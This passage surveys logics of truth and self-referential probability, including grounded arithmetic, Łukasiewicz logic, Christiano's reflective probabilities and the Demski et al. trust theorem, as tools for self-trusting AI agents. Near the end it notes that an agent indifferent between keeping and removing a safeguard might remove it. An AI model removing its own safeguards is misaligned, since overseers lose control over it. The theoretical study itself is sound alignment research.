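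Ford proved in Isabelle that RGA is consistent and that its provable statements are exactly its true ones. RGA also proves that addition and multiplication always produce a number. Every universal claim that RGA refutes has an explicit counterexample, so an agent that learns that not all future states meet its standard can also find one that fails.

Another of Ford's theorems is less welcome. For some families of statements, RGA proves every instance while the universal claim has no truth value at all. The reason is that a program can list RGA's truths. Let p be any program that works on the log, and let S(n) be "p has deleted nothing by step n". RGA can settle S(n) for any particular n by running p for n steps. Now suppose "for every n, S(n)" were true for every program that never deletes anything:

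1. A program that lists RGA's truths would eventually list this claim for each harmless p.
2. Running a harmful p would eventually reveal a deletion.
3. Doing both at once would therefore determine, for any p, whether it ever deletes anything.

No program can do this, by Rice's theorem. So there is a harmless p for which every S(n) is provable but "for every n, S(n)" is not true. It isn't false either, because there is no counterexample. If n numbers the agent's future states, the agent can prove for each state separately that it meets the standard, but "all future states meet the standard" has no truth value.

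An agent that reasons in consistent classical arithmetic also fails to prove the universal claim for some harmless programs, but its designers can still call the claim true. A defender of RGA could say that nobody is entitled to call it true without a uniform reason. A supervisor who asks whether p will ever delete an entry would find that hard to accept, since the question seems to have an answer. Ford's theorem itself depends on a similar fact, that each of infinitely many instances is provable, and this fact is proved in Isabelle's classical logic.

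In practice, the agent can avoid the problem by setting a deadline. "The log stays clean for the next million steps" always has a truth value, because a computation can check every step. Without a deadline, the agent needs a single argument that covers all future steps, for example that p contains no instruction that can delete anything.

### A truth predicate for the whole language

*Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, August 2026) defines a truth predicate for RGA's full language, including quantifiers, as a term of RGA itself. The predicate is built from a program that always halts and checks RGA's computations step by step. Isabelle checked that the predicate is adequate in both directions.

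Tarski's theorem doesn't rule this out because it concerns classical theories that contain every instance of his schema. In grounded arithmetic, proving an "if and only if" requires proofs that both sides have values. For D, neither side has a value, so the schema's instance for D can't be used to derive a contradiction. RGA's truths are also a smaller set than those of classical arithmetic. They all correspond to computations that halt, so an arithmetical term can search for them.

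The agent can therefore write "my successor's verdict is true" in its own language. Ford also proved that whenever RGA proves a formula, it proves that the formula is true. But this gives a separate theorem for each formula, which does not guarantee that RGA proves the single sentence "everything RGA proves is true".

### Can grounded arithmetic prove its own consistency?

Isabelle has checked proofs that BGA and RGA are consistent. The proofs use a strong classical logic to reason about the two systems, and they don't show that either system can prove its own consistency.

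Bobrow and colleagues suspect that grounded arithmetic can prove its own consistency. They write that Gödel's second theorem "appears not to translate" because the diagonal lemma is not provable at full strength. They see no obvious obstacle to a self-consistency proof, but call checking this an important next step. In the March talk, Ford likewise said that the usual proof of Gödel's theorem doesn't work, and left open whether the system can prove itself consistent. The theorem could still hold for grounded arithmetic even if that proof fails.

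In fact, a version of Gödel's argument seems to survive. Let G be "no number codes a proof of G". The agent doesn't need the diagonal lemma's "if and only if" here, because it can build G so that G and its description are interchangeable. Suppose a grounded system with induction and quantifiers proves that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose the number n codes a proof of G.
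2. Checking n is a calculation, and retracing it gives a proof that some number codes a proof of G.
3. The proof coded by n establishes the opposite, so the two combine into a proof of 0 = 1.
4. No number codes such a proof, so n does not code a proof of G.
5. This holds for an unspecified n, so no number codes a proof of G.

Line 5 is G, so the system has proved G. That proof has a code number, which makes G false, and the system is inconsistent. The contradiction rule in line 4 requires a proof that "n codes a proof of G" has a value, which is easy to give because checking a proof always halts. The argument never has to show that G has a value. It assumes that the system can verify lines 2 and 3 for an unspecified n. RGA has induction and a verified proof-checker for itself, so it probably can, and if so, it can't prove its own consistency.

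Trusting a successor is no easier. The agent wants "if RGA proves that action a is safe, then a is safe", which in grounded arithmetic means "either RGA does not prove that a is safe, or a is safe". According to *Fact and Fiction in Grounded Set Theory* (Ford, 2026), RGA can prove an "or" only if it can prove one of the halves. Proving the first half would amount to proving RGA's own consistency, since an inconsistent system proves everything. If RGA can't do that, it can prove the implication only for actions it can already prove safe. By Löb's theorem, the same limit applies to classical systems.

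### One idealising rule

Ford (2026) adds one rule to RGA in *Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic*. Under this rule, a universal claim has a value if every instance of it provably has one. Ford calls the resulting system OGA, for "omega grounded arithmetic".

The agent can show that "p has deleted nothing by step n" has a value for any n, so OGA certifies that "p never deletes anything" has one too. This doesn't guarantee that OGA can find the value. Some certified sentences, including the Gödel sentence, are neither provable nor refutable, and Ford calls these "fictions". OGA's semantics assigns each fiction a value built from the system's own open questions, so that a fiction is "exactly as true as a named open question". Ford stresses that these values are not degrees of truth.

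Under this rule, truth no longer means that a computation halts. A program can still list OGA's theorems, but not its truths. As with supervaluation, an agent may prove "plan 1 or plan 2 is acceptable" without being able to prove either plan acceptable.

OGA lets the agent adopt fictions as axioms. Ford proved that adding any finite number of true fictions keeps the system consistent, and that each fiction has a computable record of the open questions it depends on. Fictions adopted on weaker grounds than truth can conflict with one another. The record would help a supervisor see what an agent has taken on trust. But it doesn't show which fictions are true, so adopting one, like adding a reflection principle, requires grounds from outside the old system.

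The idealising rule also makes Löb's theorem harder to avoid. "OGA proves S" means that some number codes a proof of S, and each instance has a value because checking a proof halts. OGA can therefore certify that "OGA proves S" has a value, so the ordinary rules for contradiction and implication apply to it. Löb's proof should then work as it does in PKF.

### What the agent gives up

The extra premises make proofs longer. Kehrli (2025), in *Formalizing Grounded Arithmetic atop Isabelle/Pure*, notes that many of the weakened rules require explicit proofs that parts of an expression halt. Srikanth and Ford report that Kehrli's work shows these conditions can be easy to meet, though the full overhead is still unknown. For functions like "n is even", induction on n is enough to prove halting, and the agent can then reason classically about the results. Ford said in the March talk that learning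 to think this way took several years and was not easy, but admitted that one person's experience is not a trend.

Proving that a computation never halts is also harder, because there is no finished run to retrace. Ford wrote that grounded arithmetic was not immediately concerned with such proofs. Srikanth and Ford proved from outside the system that C and D never halt, but they had not yet done the same for Yablo's paradox, an infinite list of sentences each of which says that all later ones are false. An agent would face this paradox if every version of the agent committed to the claim that no later version's commitments are met. Showing that such a commitment never gets a value also requires showing that the search for a general proof never succeeds.

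In his talk, Ford postponed a strong sense of "not true" that would apply to sentences without a value, calling it "Not My Problem (for now)". In grounded arithmetic, "not S" is true only if S is false, so the agent can't report that D has no verdict by writing "neither D nor 'not D'". Ford suggested writing "neither D nor 'not D' is provable" instead. But proving this about its own system would again amount to proving the system consistent.

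Counting steps is more promising. Whether D halts within k steps always has an answer, so Bobrow and colleagues think that grounded arithmetic can itself prove, by the descent argument, that no k is enough. The agent could then tell its supervisor that the check on D will never finish. Bobrow and colleagues also considered a general test for missing values, but found that it never halts on a strengthened liar, a sentence that says it is neither true nor without a value. As with Field's "determinately", a stronger test may handle that sentence but will fail on another.

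## Do degrees of truth or probabilities do better?

The theories of truth so far use a handful of statuses, such as true, false, both and undefined. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz devised a logic in which the value of a sentence can be any number from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). If S has the value s and R has the value r, the rules are:

| Sentence | Value |
|---|---|
| not S | 1 − s |
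| S and R | the smaller of s and r |
| S or R | the larger of s and r |
| if S, then R | 1 if s ≤ r, otherwise 1 − (s − r) |
| S is met | s |

As in Kleene's logic, "every" works like a long "and", and "some" like a long "or", so the value of an "every" sentence is the greatest number that is no larger than any instance's value.

Suppose the log is clean. Then A and B have the value 1. D has the same value as "not D", so d = 1 − d, and d is ½. C can have any value c. E has the smallest of the five values, including its own, so it can be any number from 0 up to the smaller of c and ½. If the log contains a deletion, A, B and E are all 0.

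So far this looks like Kleene's logic with "undefined" renamed "one half", but its "if" is much better, because "If D, then D" and every instance of Tarski's schema have the value 1. The policy "if a plan is approved, so are its sub-plans" is also completely true, because "S and R" never has a higher value than R. The agent can mark this policy as met even when one of the plans depends on D, which it could not do in KF or PKF.

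Curry's sentence X, "If X is met, then 0 = 1", gets the value ½, like D. The argument from X to 0 = 1 fails because it uses an assumption twice. It infers "if X, then 0 = 1", which has the value ½, from "if X, then (if X, then 0 = 1)", which has the value 1.

The logic also has a strict "and", which adds up the amounts by which its parts fall short of 1 and subtracts the total from 1, stopping at 0. Two sentences with the value 0.9 therefore give 0.8. If E joins its five parts with the strict "and", D alone subtracts 0.5, so if E were above 0, it would have to be at least 0.5 lower than itself. E is therefore 0, or completely false, as it is at Kripke's largest intrinsic fixed point.

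### Why a finite list always has a solution

If we guess a value between 0 and 1 for each sentence in a finite list, evaluating the sentences on that guess gives each a new value, and small changes in the guess cause only small changes in the result. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list of values unchanged. Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson (2000), in *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic*, investigated whether arithmetic can have a truth predicate in this logic. In *Minutes*, a record of a logic group's discussion of their paper, Clemens (2008) outlines how they used Brouwer's theorem to satisfy any finite number of instances of Tarski's schema over the ordinary natural numbers. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so no proof can derive a contradiction from arithmetic and the whole schema.

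A finite number of truth values would not be enough. The sentence "If this sentence is met, then if it is met, 0 = 1" needs the value ⅔, which a logic with only 0, ½ and 1 lacks. According to Bacon (2011), in *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency*, Moh Shaw-Kwei showed that for any finite number of values, a longer sentence of this kind needs a value that is missing.

Continuity also limits what the agent can report. The value of an operator meaning "not completely true" would have to jump from 1 to 0 when its sentence reached the value 1, and the strengthened liar paradox would return. The agent can only approximate such a jump. For example, a strict "or" adds values up to a maximum of 1, so joining n copies of S with it gives a sentence that is completely true whenever S has a value of at least 1/n. The liar built from this approximation has the value 1/(n + 1) without contradiction.

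### Restall's infinite sequence

Infinitely many sentences can make the equations unsolvable. Let Rₙ be n copies of a sentence R joined by the strict "and", and let R be the following sentence, which the diagonal lemma supplies:

- (R) Not every one of R₁, R₂, R₃, … is met.

Suppose R has the value 1. Then every Rₙ has the value 1, so "every Rₙ is met" also has the value 1, and R has the value 0. Suppose instead that R falls short of 1 by δ. Then Rₙ falls short by nδ, and for a large enough n its value is 0. So "every Rₙ is met" has the value 0, and R has the value 1. Both suppositions lead to a contradiction, so R can't consistently have any value.

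Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, concluded that the theory is ω-inconsistent. It proves R, and therefore "Rₙ is met" for each number n, but it also proves that not every Rₙ is met. The theory avoids outright contradiction because it still has models with extra "nonstandard" numbers, larger than all the ordinary ones, where the exceptions occur. An agent that reasoned in this theory could certify each item in a series and still assert that some item fails.

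Barrio and Da Re, in *Truth without Standard Models*, concede that the theory proves nothing false about ordinary arithmetic, but object that it can no longer be about the ordinary numbers, and that in every model "true" applies to objects that are not the codes of any sentence. Shunsuke Yatabe defends such theories because the definitions behind these strange sentences also describe infinite processes useful in computer science. Barrio and Da Re reply that KF allows similar definitions and has a model with only the ordinary numbers. Their objection seems decisive for an agent that needs "every future state" to mean the states that will actually occur.

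Clemens reports that the theory becomes outright inconsistent if the agent adds the general laws that truth commutes with "not" and with the strict "and" for all sentences. The logic doesn't help with Löb's theorem either. Restall proved that arithmetic in Łukasiewicz's logic collapses into classical arithmetic, so "F proves S" always has the value 0 or 1, and Löb's proof can use it any number of times.

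Bacon traces the ω-inconsistency to the rule that lets us infer "there is something such that if A, then it is F" from "if A, then something is F". In Łukasiewicz's logic, "something is F" can have the value 1 even if no single thing is completely F, because the values of the instances may approach 1 without reaching it. Bacon describes two slightly weaker logics that lack the rule, but has not shown that either can support a truth predicate over the ordinary numbers.

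Replacing "every" with an infinitely long strict "and" doesn't work. Fjellstad and Olsen (2020), in *IKT$^ω$ and Łukasiewicz-models*, show that the resulting models are inconsistent with transparent truth. For example, no value works for a sentence that denies an infinite strict conjunction of copies of itself. If its value is below 1, the shortfalls add up until the conjunction is 0, which makes the sentence 1. If its value is 1, the conjunction is also 1, which makes the sentence 0.

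### Infinitesimals and prices

Since the paradox arises because any shortfall δ eventually adds up to 1, one might let δ be infinitesimal, meaning greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The hyperreal numbers contain such infinitesimals, along with infinite whole numbers. "Every" needs a new definition, because a sequence such as 1, ½, ¼, … has no greatest lower bound among the hyperreals. Any infinitesimal is below the whole sequence, but so is its double. The repair therefore lets "every" range over N cases, where N is an infinite whole number, and takes the smallest value. Restall's sentence then has a solution:

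1. If R has the value 1 − δ, the lowest value in the sequence is 1 − Nδ.
2. R denies that all are met, so its value is 1 − (1 − Nδ), which is Nδ.
3. So 1 − δ = Nδ, and δ = 1/(N + 1).

R is then infinitesimally less than completely true. This solves the equation for R, but its proponents do not claim to have proved that a whole theory of truth works this way. They worry that if "every" covers only N numbers, the theory no longer contains all of arithmetic, since the sum of two numbers may exceed N. They also suspect that they may have only recreated Tarski's hierarchy, a series of theories each able to express truth for smaller theories but not for itself.

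A later proposal uses the same logic for a market in which traders buy and sell sentences, and the price of a sentence is its truth value. One trader has infinitely more money than the others and enforces the theorems of arithmetic as a program proves them. On day n the market contains only finitely many sentences, so some prices satisfy Tarski's schema, with the ordinary number n replacing the infinite number N. The agent can therefore start with a finite list and add to it, but the prices aren't guaranteed to settle. If the truth value of a sentence were instead defined as the price it approaches in the long run, the schema would probably fail for some sentences, because no program can always predict the long run, and even the long-run prices could be wrong.

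### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

A probability differs from a degree of truth. In Łukasiewicz's logic, "D or not D" has the value ½ when D does, but every probability function gives it probability 1. One can think of the probability of a sentence as the share of possible interpretations in which it is true, with some interpretations weighted more heavily than others. Each interpretation obeys classical logic, so the agent can keep reasoning classically and be uncertain only about which interpretation is correct.

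Suppose the agent's language contains a symbol P for its own probabilities. Ideally, the agent would know them exactly, so that for every sentence S and all rational numbers a and b:

a < P(S) < b if and only if P("a < P(S) < b") = 1.

No coherent probability function satisfies this. Let G be the sentence "The probability of G is less than 1". If P(G) is less than 1, the agent is certain that P(G) is less than 1, and so is certain of G, which means P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, the agent is certain that P(G) is less than 1, so by the exact principle P(G) is less than 1.

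In a 2013 draft, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász kept only half of the principle:

If a < P(S) < b, then P("a < P(S) < b") = 1.

The agent then knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that presented the result, gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If the agent gave the statement more than 30%, it would be certain of that, and would have to give it probability 0. If it gave less, it would have to give it probability 1. So the probability is exactly 30%. The agent is certain that the probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but thinks there is a 30% chance that it is slightly below 30%.

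*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches the proof that such a function exists. The proof uses a rule that takes any coherent function P′ and allows as results all the coherent functions that are certain of every correct statement of the form "P′(S) lies between a and b". The 30% statement then gets probability 1 if the guess is below 30%, probability 0 if it is above 30%, and any probability if it is exactly 30%, so a vertical line joins the two halves of the graph. Brouwer's theorem does not cover rules that allow several results, but Kakutani's fixed-point theorem does. It guarantees that some function is among its own results, and this function satisfies the half-principle for all sentences at once.

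MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Under the half-principle, however, P(G) must be 1, so the agent is certain that P(G) is less than 1, which is false. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* compared this to a glut. The agent accepts slightly too many statements with "less than" and slightly too few with "less than or equal to".

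This is close to Restall's problem. The agent is certain that the probability of G is at most 1 − 1/n for some n, but for each particular n it is certain that the probability is higher. Campbell-Moore (2015) observes in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* that the construction badly fails the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of "some number is F" to be the limit of the probabilities of "one of the numbers up to n is F". An agent that fails this condition could be certain that the log will be damaged on some day, but also certain of each day that the log will not be damaged on that day. The known failures, however, involve sentences about probability or truth.

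The existence proof also gives no method for computing the probabilities. And the agent can't be certain of the general statement that its probabilities obey the half-principle, because a contradiction would follow. So the agent still can't fully endorse its own way of assigning probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* warned that its result did not yet remove the Löbian obstacle.

Commenters also found that an agent using such probabilities to make decisions can choose the smaller payoff. Let H be "The probability of H is less than 10%". The agent can take a fixed 5 dollars, or a gamble that pays 10 dollars if H is false and nothing if H is true. P(H) must be exactly 10%, so H is false and the gamble would pay 10 dollars. But suppose the agent is practically certain that it will take the 5 dollars. The half-principle hardly limits its beliefs about what would happen if it gambled,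 so it can consistently believe that H would then probably be true. It therefore takes the 5 dollars, as it predicted.

### Probabilities with gaps

Campbell-Moore combines probability with Kripke's construction. At each possible world, the agent assigns a probability to every set of worlds. "The probability of S is at least 70%" becomes true once S is true in worlds with a combined probability of at least 70%. It becomes false once S is false in worlds with a combined probability above 30%, because filling the remaining gaps could never bring S up to 70%. The procedure is monotone, so it has fixed points. Some sentences end up with a range instead of a single probability.

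Suppose the agent thinks that there is a 90% chance of a clean log. At the least fixed point, the list looks like this:

| Commitment | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 90% |
| B | 90% |
| C | anywhere from 0% to 100% |
| D | anywhere from 0% to 100% |
| E | anywhere from 0% to 90% |

E is false in the worlds with a deletion and undefined in the others, so the agent can at least tell its supervisor that E has no more than a 90% chance of being true. This is more informative than the gap that Kripke's construction would assign. Campbell-Moore's account also satisfies a suitable version of the Gaifman condition if the probabilities of the worlds are countably additive.

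The ranges also help with introspection. Let π be the sentence "The probability of π is less than ½". An agent with ordinary probabilities cannot reliably tell whether it gives π a probability of at least ½. If it does and is more than 50% confident that it does, it is more than 50% confident that π is false, so it gives π less than ½. If it gives π less than ½ and is more than 50% confident of that, it gives π more than ½. Campbell-Moore restates the introspection principle with a truth predicate, so that if it is *true* that the probability of S is at least 70%, the agent is certain that it is at least 70%. This principle is consistent for an agent that is certain of its own probabilities for sets of worlds, because at the least fixed point no such statement about π is true unless it holds trivially.

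Her final theory describes the fixed points in classical logic, as KF does, and has a similar oddity. It counts "The probability of π is less than ½" as false because that sentence isn't true in the fixed point, so the theory asserts "not π" even though it gives π a probability range from 0 to 1. Her axioms are complete only with a rule that derives a generalisation from infinitely many instances, and a computer can't apply such a rule directly.

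### What should a rational agent believe about the liar?

An agent that gives D a probability range from 0% to 100% has no obvious way to compare a plan that depends on D with other plans. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement about sentences like π. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-referential probability*, suggests that an agent should not bet in line with its probabilities in this case. Under either answer, an agent with a plan that matters still has to choose a default rule.

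Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, takes the more radical view that if a sentence has a gap, the claim that the agent believes it should have one too. Believers in gaps usually say instead that one should not believe such a sentence. But let β be the sentence "The agent does not believe β", and suppose β has a gap. If the agent follows the usual advice, it doesn't believe β, so β is true and has no gap. On Caie's view, if β has a gap, so does "the agent believes β", and likewise for D.

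Caie argues that this lets us keep plausible rules of rational belief that classical logic makes inconsistent. He adds that, other things being equal, we should describe an agent's mental state in whatever way makes the agent most rational, so anyone who already gives up classical logic for truth has a reason to give it up for belief as well. But Caie grants that undefined beliefs may be impossible if each belief is a separate item in the mind. He finds them natural if "believes" describes how the agent's state as a whole divides up the possibilities. An agent that stores its verdicts in a table clearly holds them as separate items, so mirroring looks like a poor design rule for it, even if it is right about people.

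Using probabilities does not by itself avoid these paradoxes. In *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, Schechter derives one from the very weak principle that a rational agent gives probability 0 to "S, and the rational probability of S is 0". The paradox uses the sentence Z, "The rational probability of Z is 0".

1. "Z, and the rational probability of Z is 0" has probability 0, by the principle.
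2. The second half is equivalent to Z, so "Z and Z" has probability 0, and so does Z.
3. That is what Z states, so the agent has proved Z.
4. A sentence that the agent has proved does not have probability 0, which contradicts line 2.

The argument doesn't use excluded middle, proof by contradiction or reasoning by cases. A believer in gaps can restrict the principle to sentences that have a rational probability, but must then say that some meaningful sentences have none. One could also deny that "Z and Z" is equivalent to Z, as with Łukasiewicz's strict "and". The half-principle gives Z probability 0, which makes Z true. It avoids the contradiction because the agent can't use the general principle about its own probabilities as a premise in its proofs.

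### Trust without proof

An agent that acts on expected value can trust its successor if it expects leaving the successor alone to turn out at least as well as changing it, even if it can't prove the successor sound. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust this way in *Understanding Trust*, and say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

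Replacing "provable" with "probable" breaks a step in Löb's proof. Suppose □S means "S has a probability of at least 90%". If S and "if S, then R" each have a probability of 90%, Field's constraint on partial beliefs guarantees R a probability of only 80%, so P2 fails. If □S means "S has probability 1", P2 holds, but P1 fails under the half-principle. For example, G has probability 1, but the agent is certain that G doesn't have probability 1. Löb's theorem still applies to any formal system the agent uses, but the agent can act on high confidence in that system instead of a proof of its soundness.

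Demski and colleagues prove their results for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows this theory chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If only its outward behaviour affects the outcome, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour without the modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single choice and has no later decisions to trust.

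In another version, the agent chooses each response separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose twice between a green button and a red one, with no memory of its first choice. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. Such an agent would have a good reason to rewrite itself.

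Their main theorem states that this agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if five assumptions hold. One is that each modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that this response is not a further modification. The other four support the steps of the proof:

1. Forcing a later response is worth no more than pretending to force it and then giving that response anyway. (The environment is fair.)
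2. This is worth no more than the best possible pair of an unmodified action now and a response later.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well as that best pair if its later response is "whatever belongs to the best pair", even if it doesn't know which response that is. (It has faith in its own optimisation.)
4. It is certain that the response it would choose separately is also the one that belongs to the best pair. (Its choices coordinate.)
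5. It is certain that it will in fact choose its later response by its usual procedure. (It knows how it decides.)

So some unmodified action is worth at least as much as the modification. The agent only has to know how it will make its later choice, not what it will choose. This is what an agent needs to trust a successor that may know more than it does, and neither the logical approaches nor the first theorem provided it so directly.

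The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, however. Demski and colleagues compare the faith in step 3 to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The fourth assumption excludes the button problem by stipulation. The theorem also allows ties, so an agent that is indifferent between keeping and removing a safeguard might still remove it. The theorem shows only that the agent sees no gain in changing how it pursues its goals, not that those goals are good.

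The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The half-principle allows these only approximately, and nobody can compute them by Christiano's method. Demski and colleagues would rather build on logical induction, a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before one can prove or refute them. Its early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which is a serious problem for an agent that decides by what it would have wanted at the start. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra conditions on these probabilities will give a more realistic theorem, but have not yet proved one.
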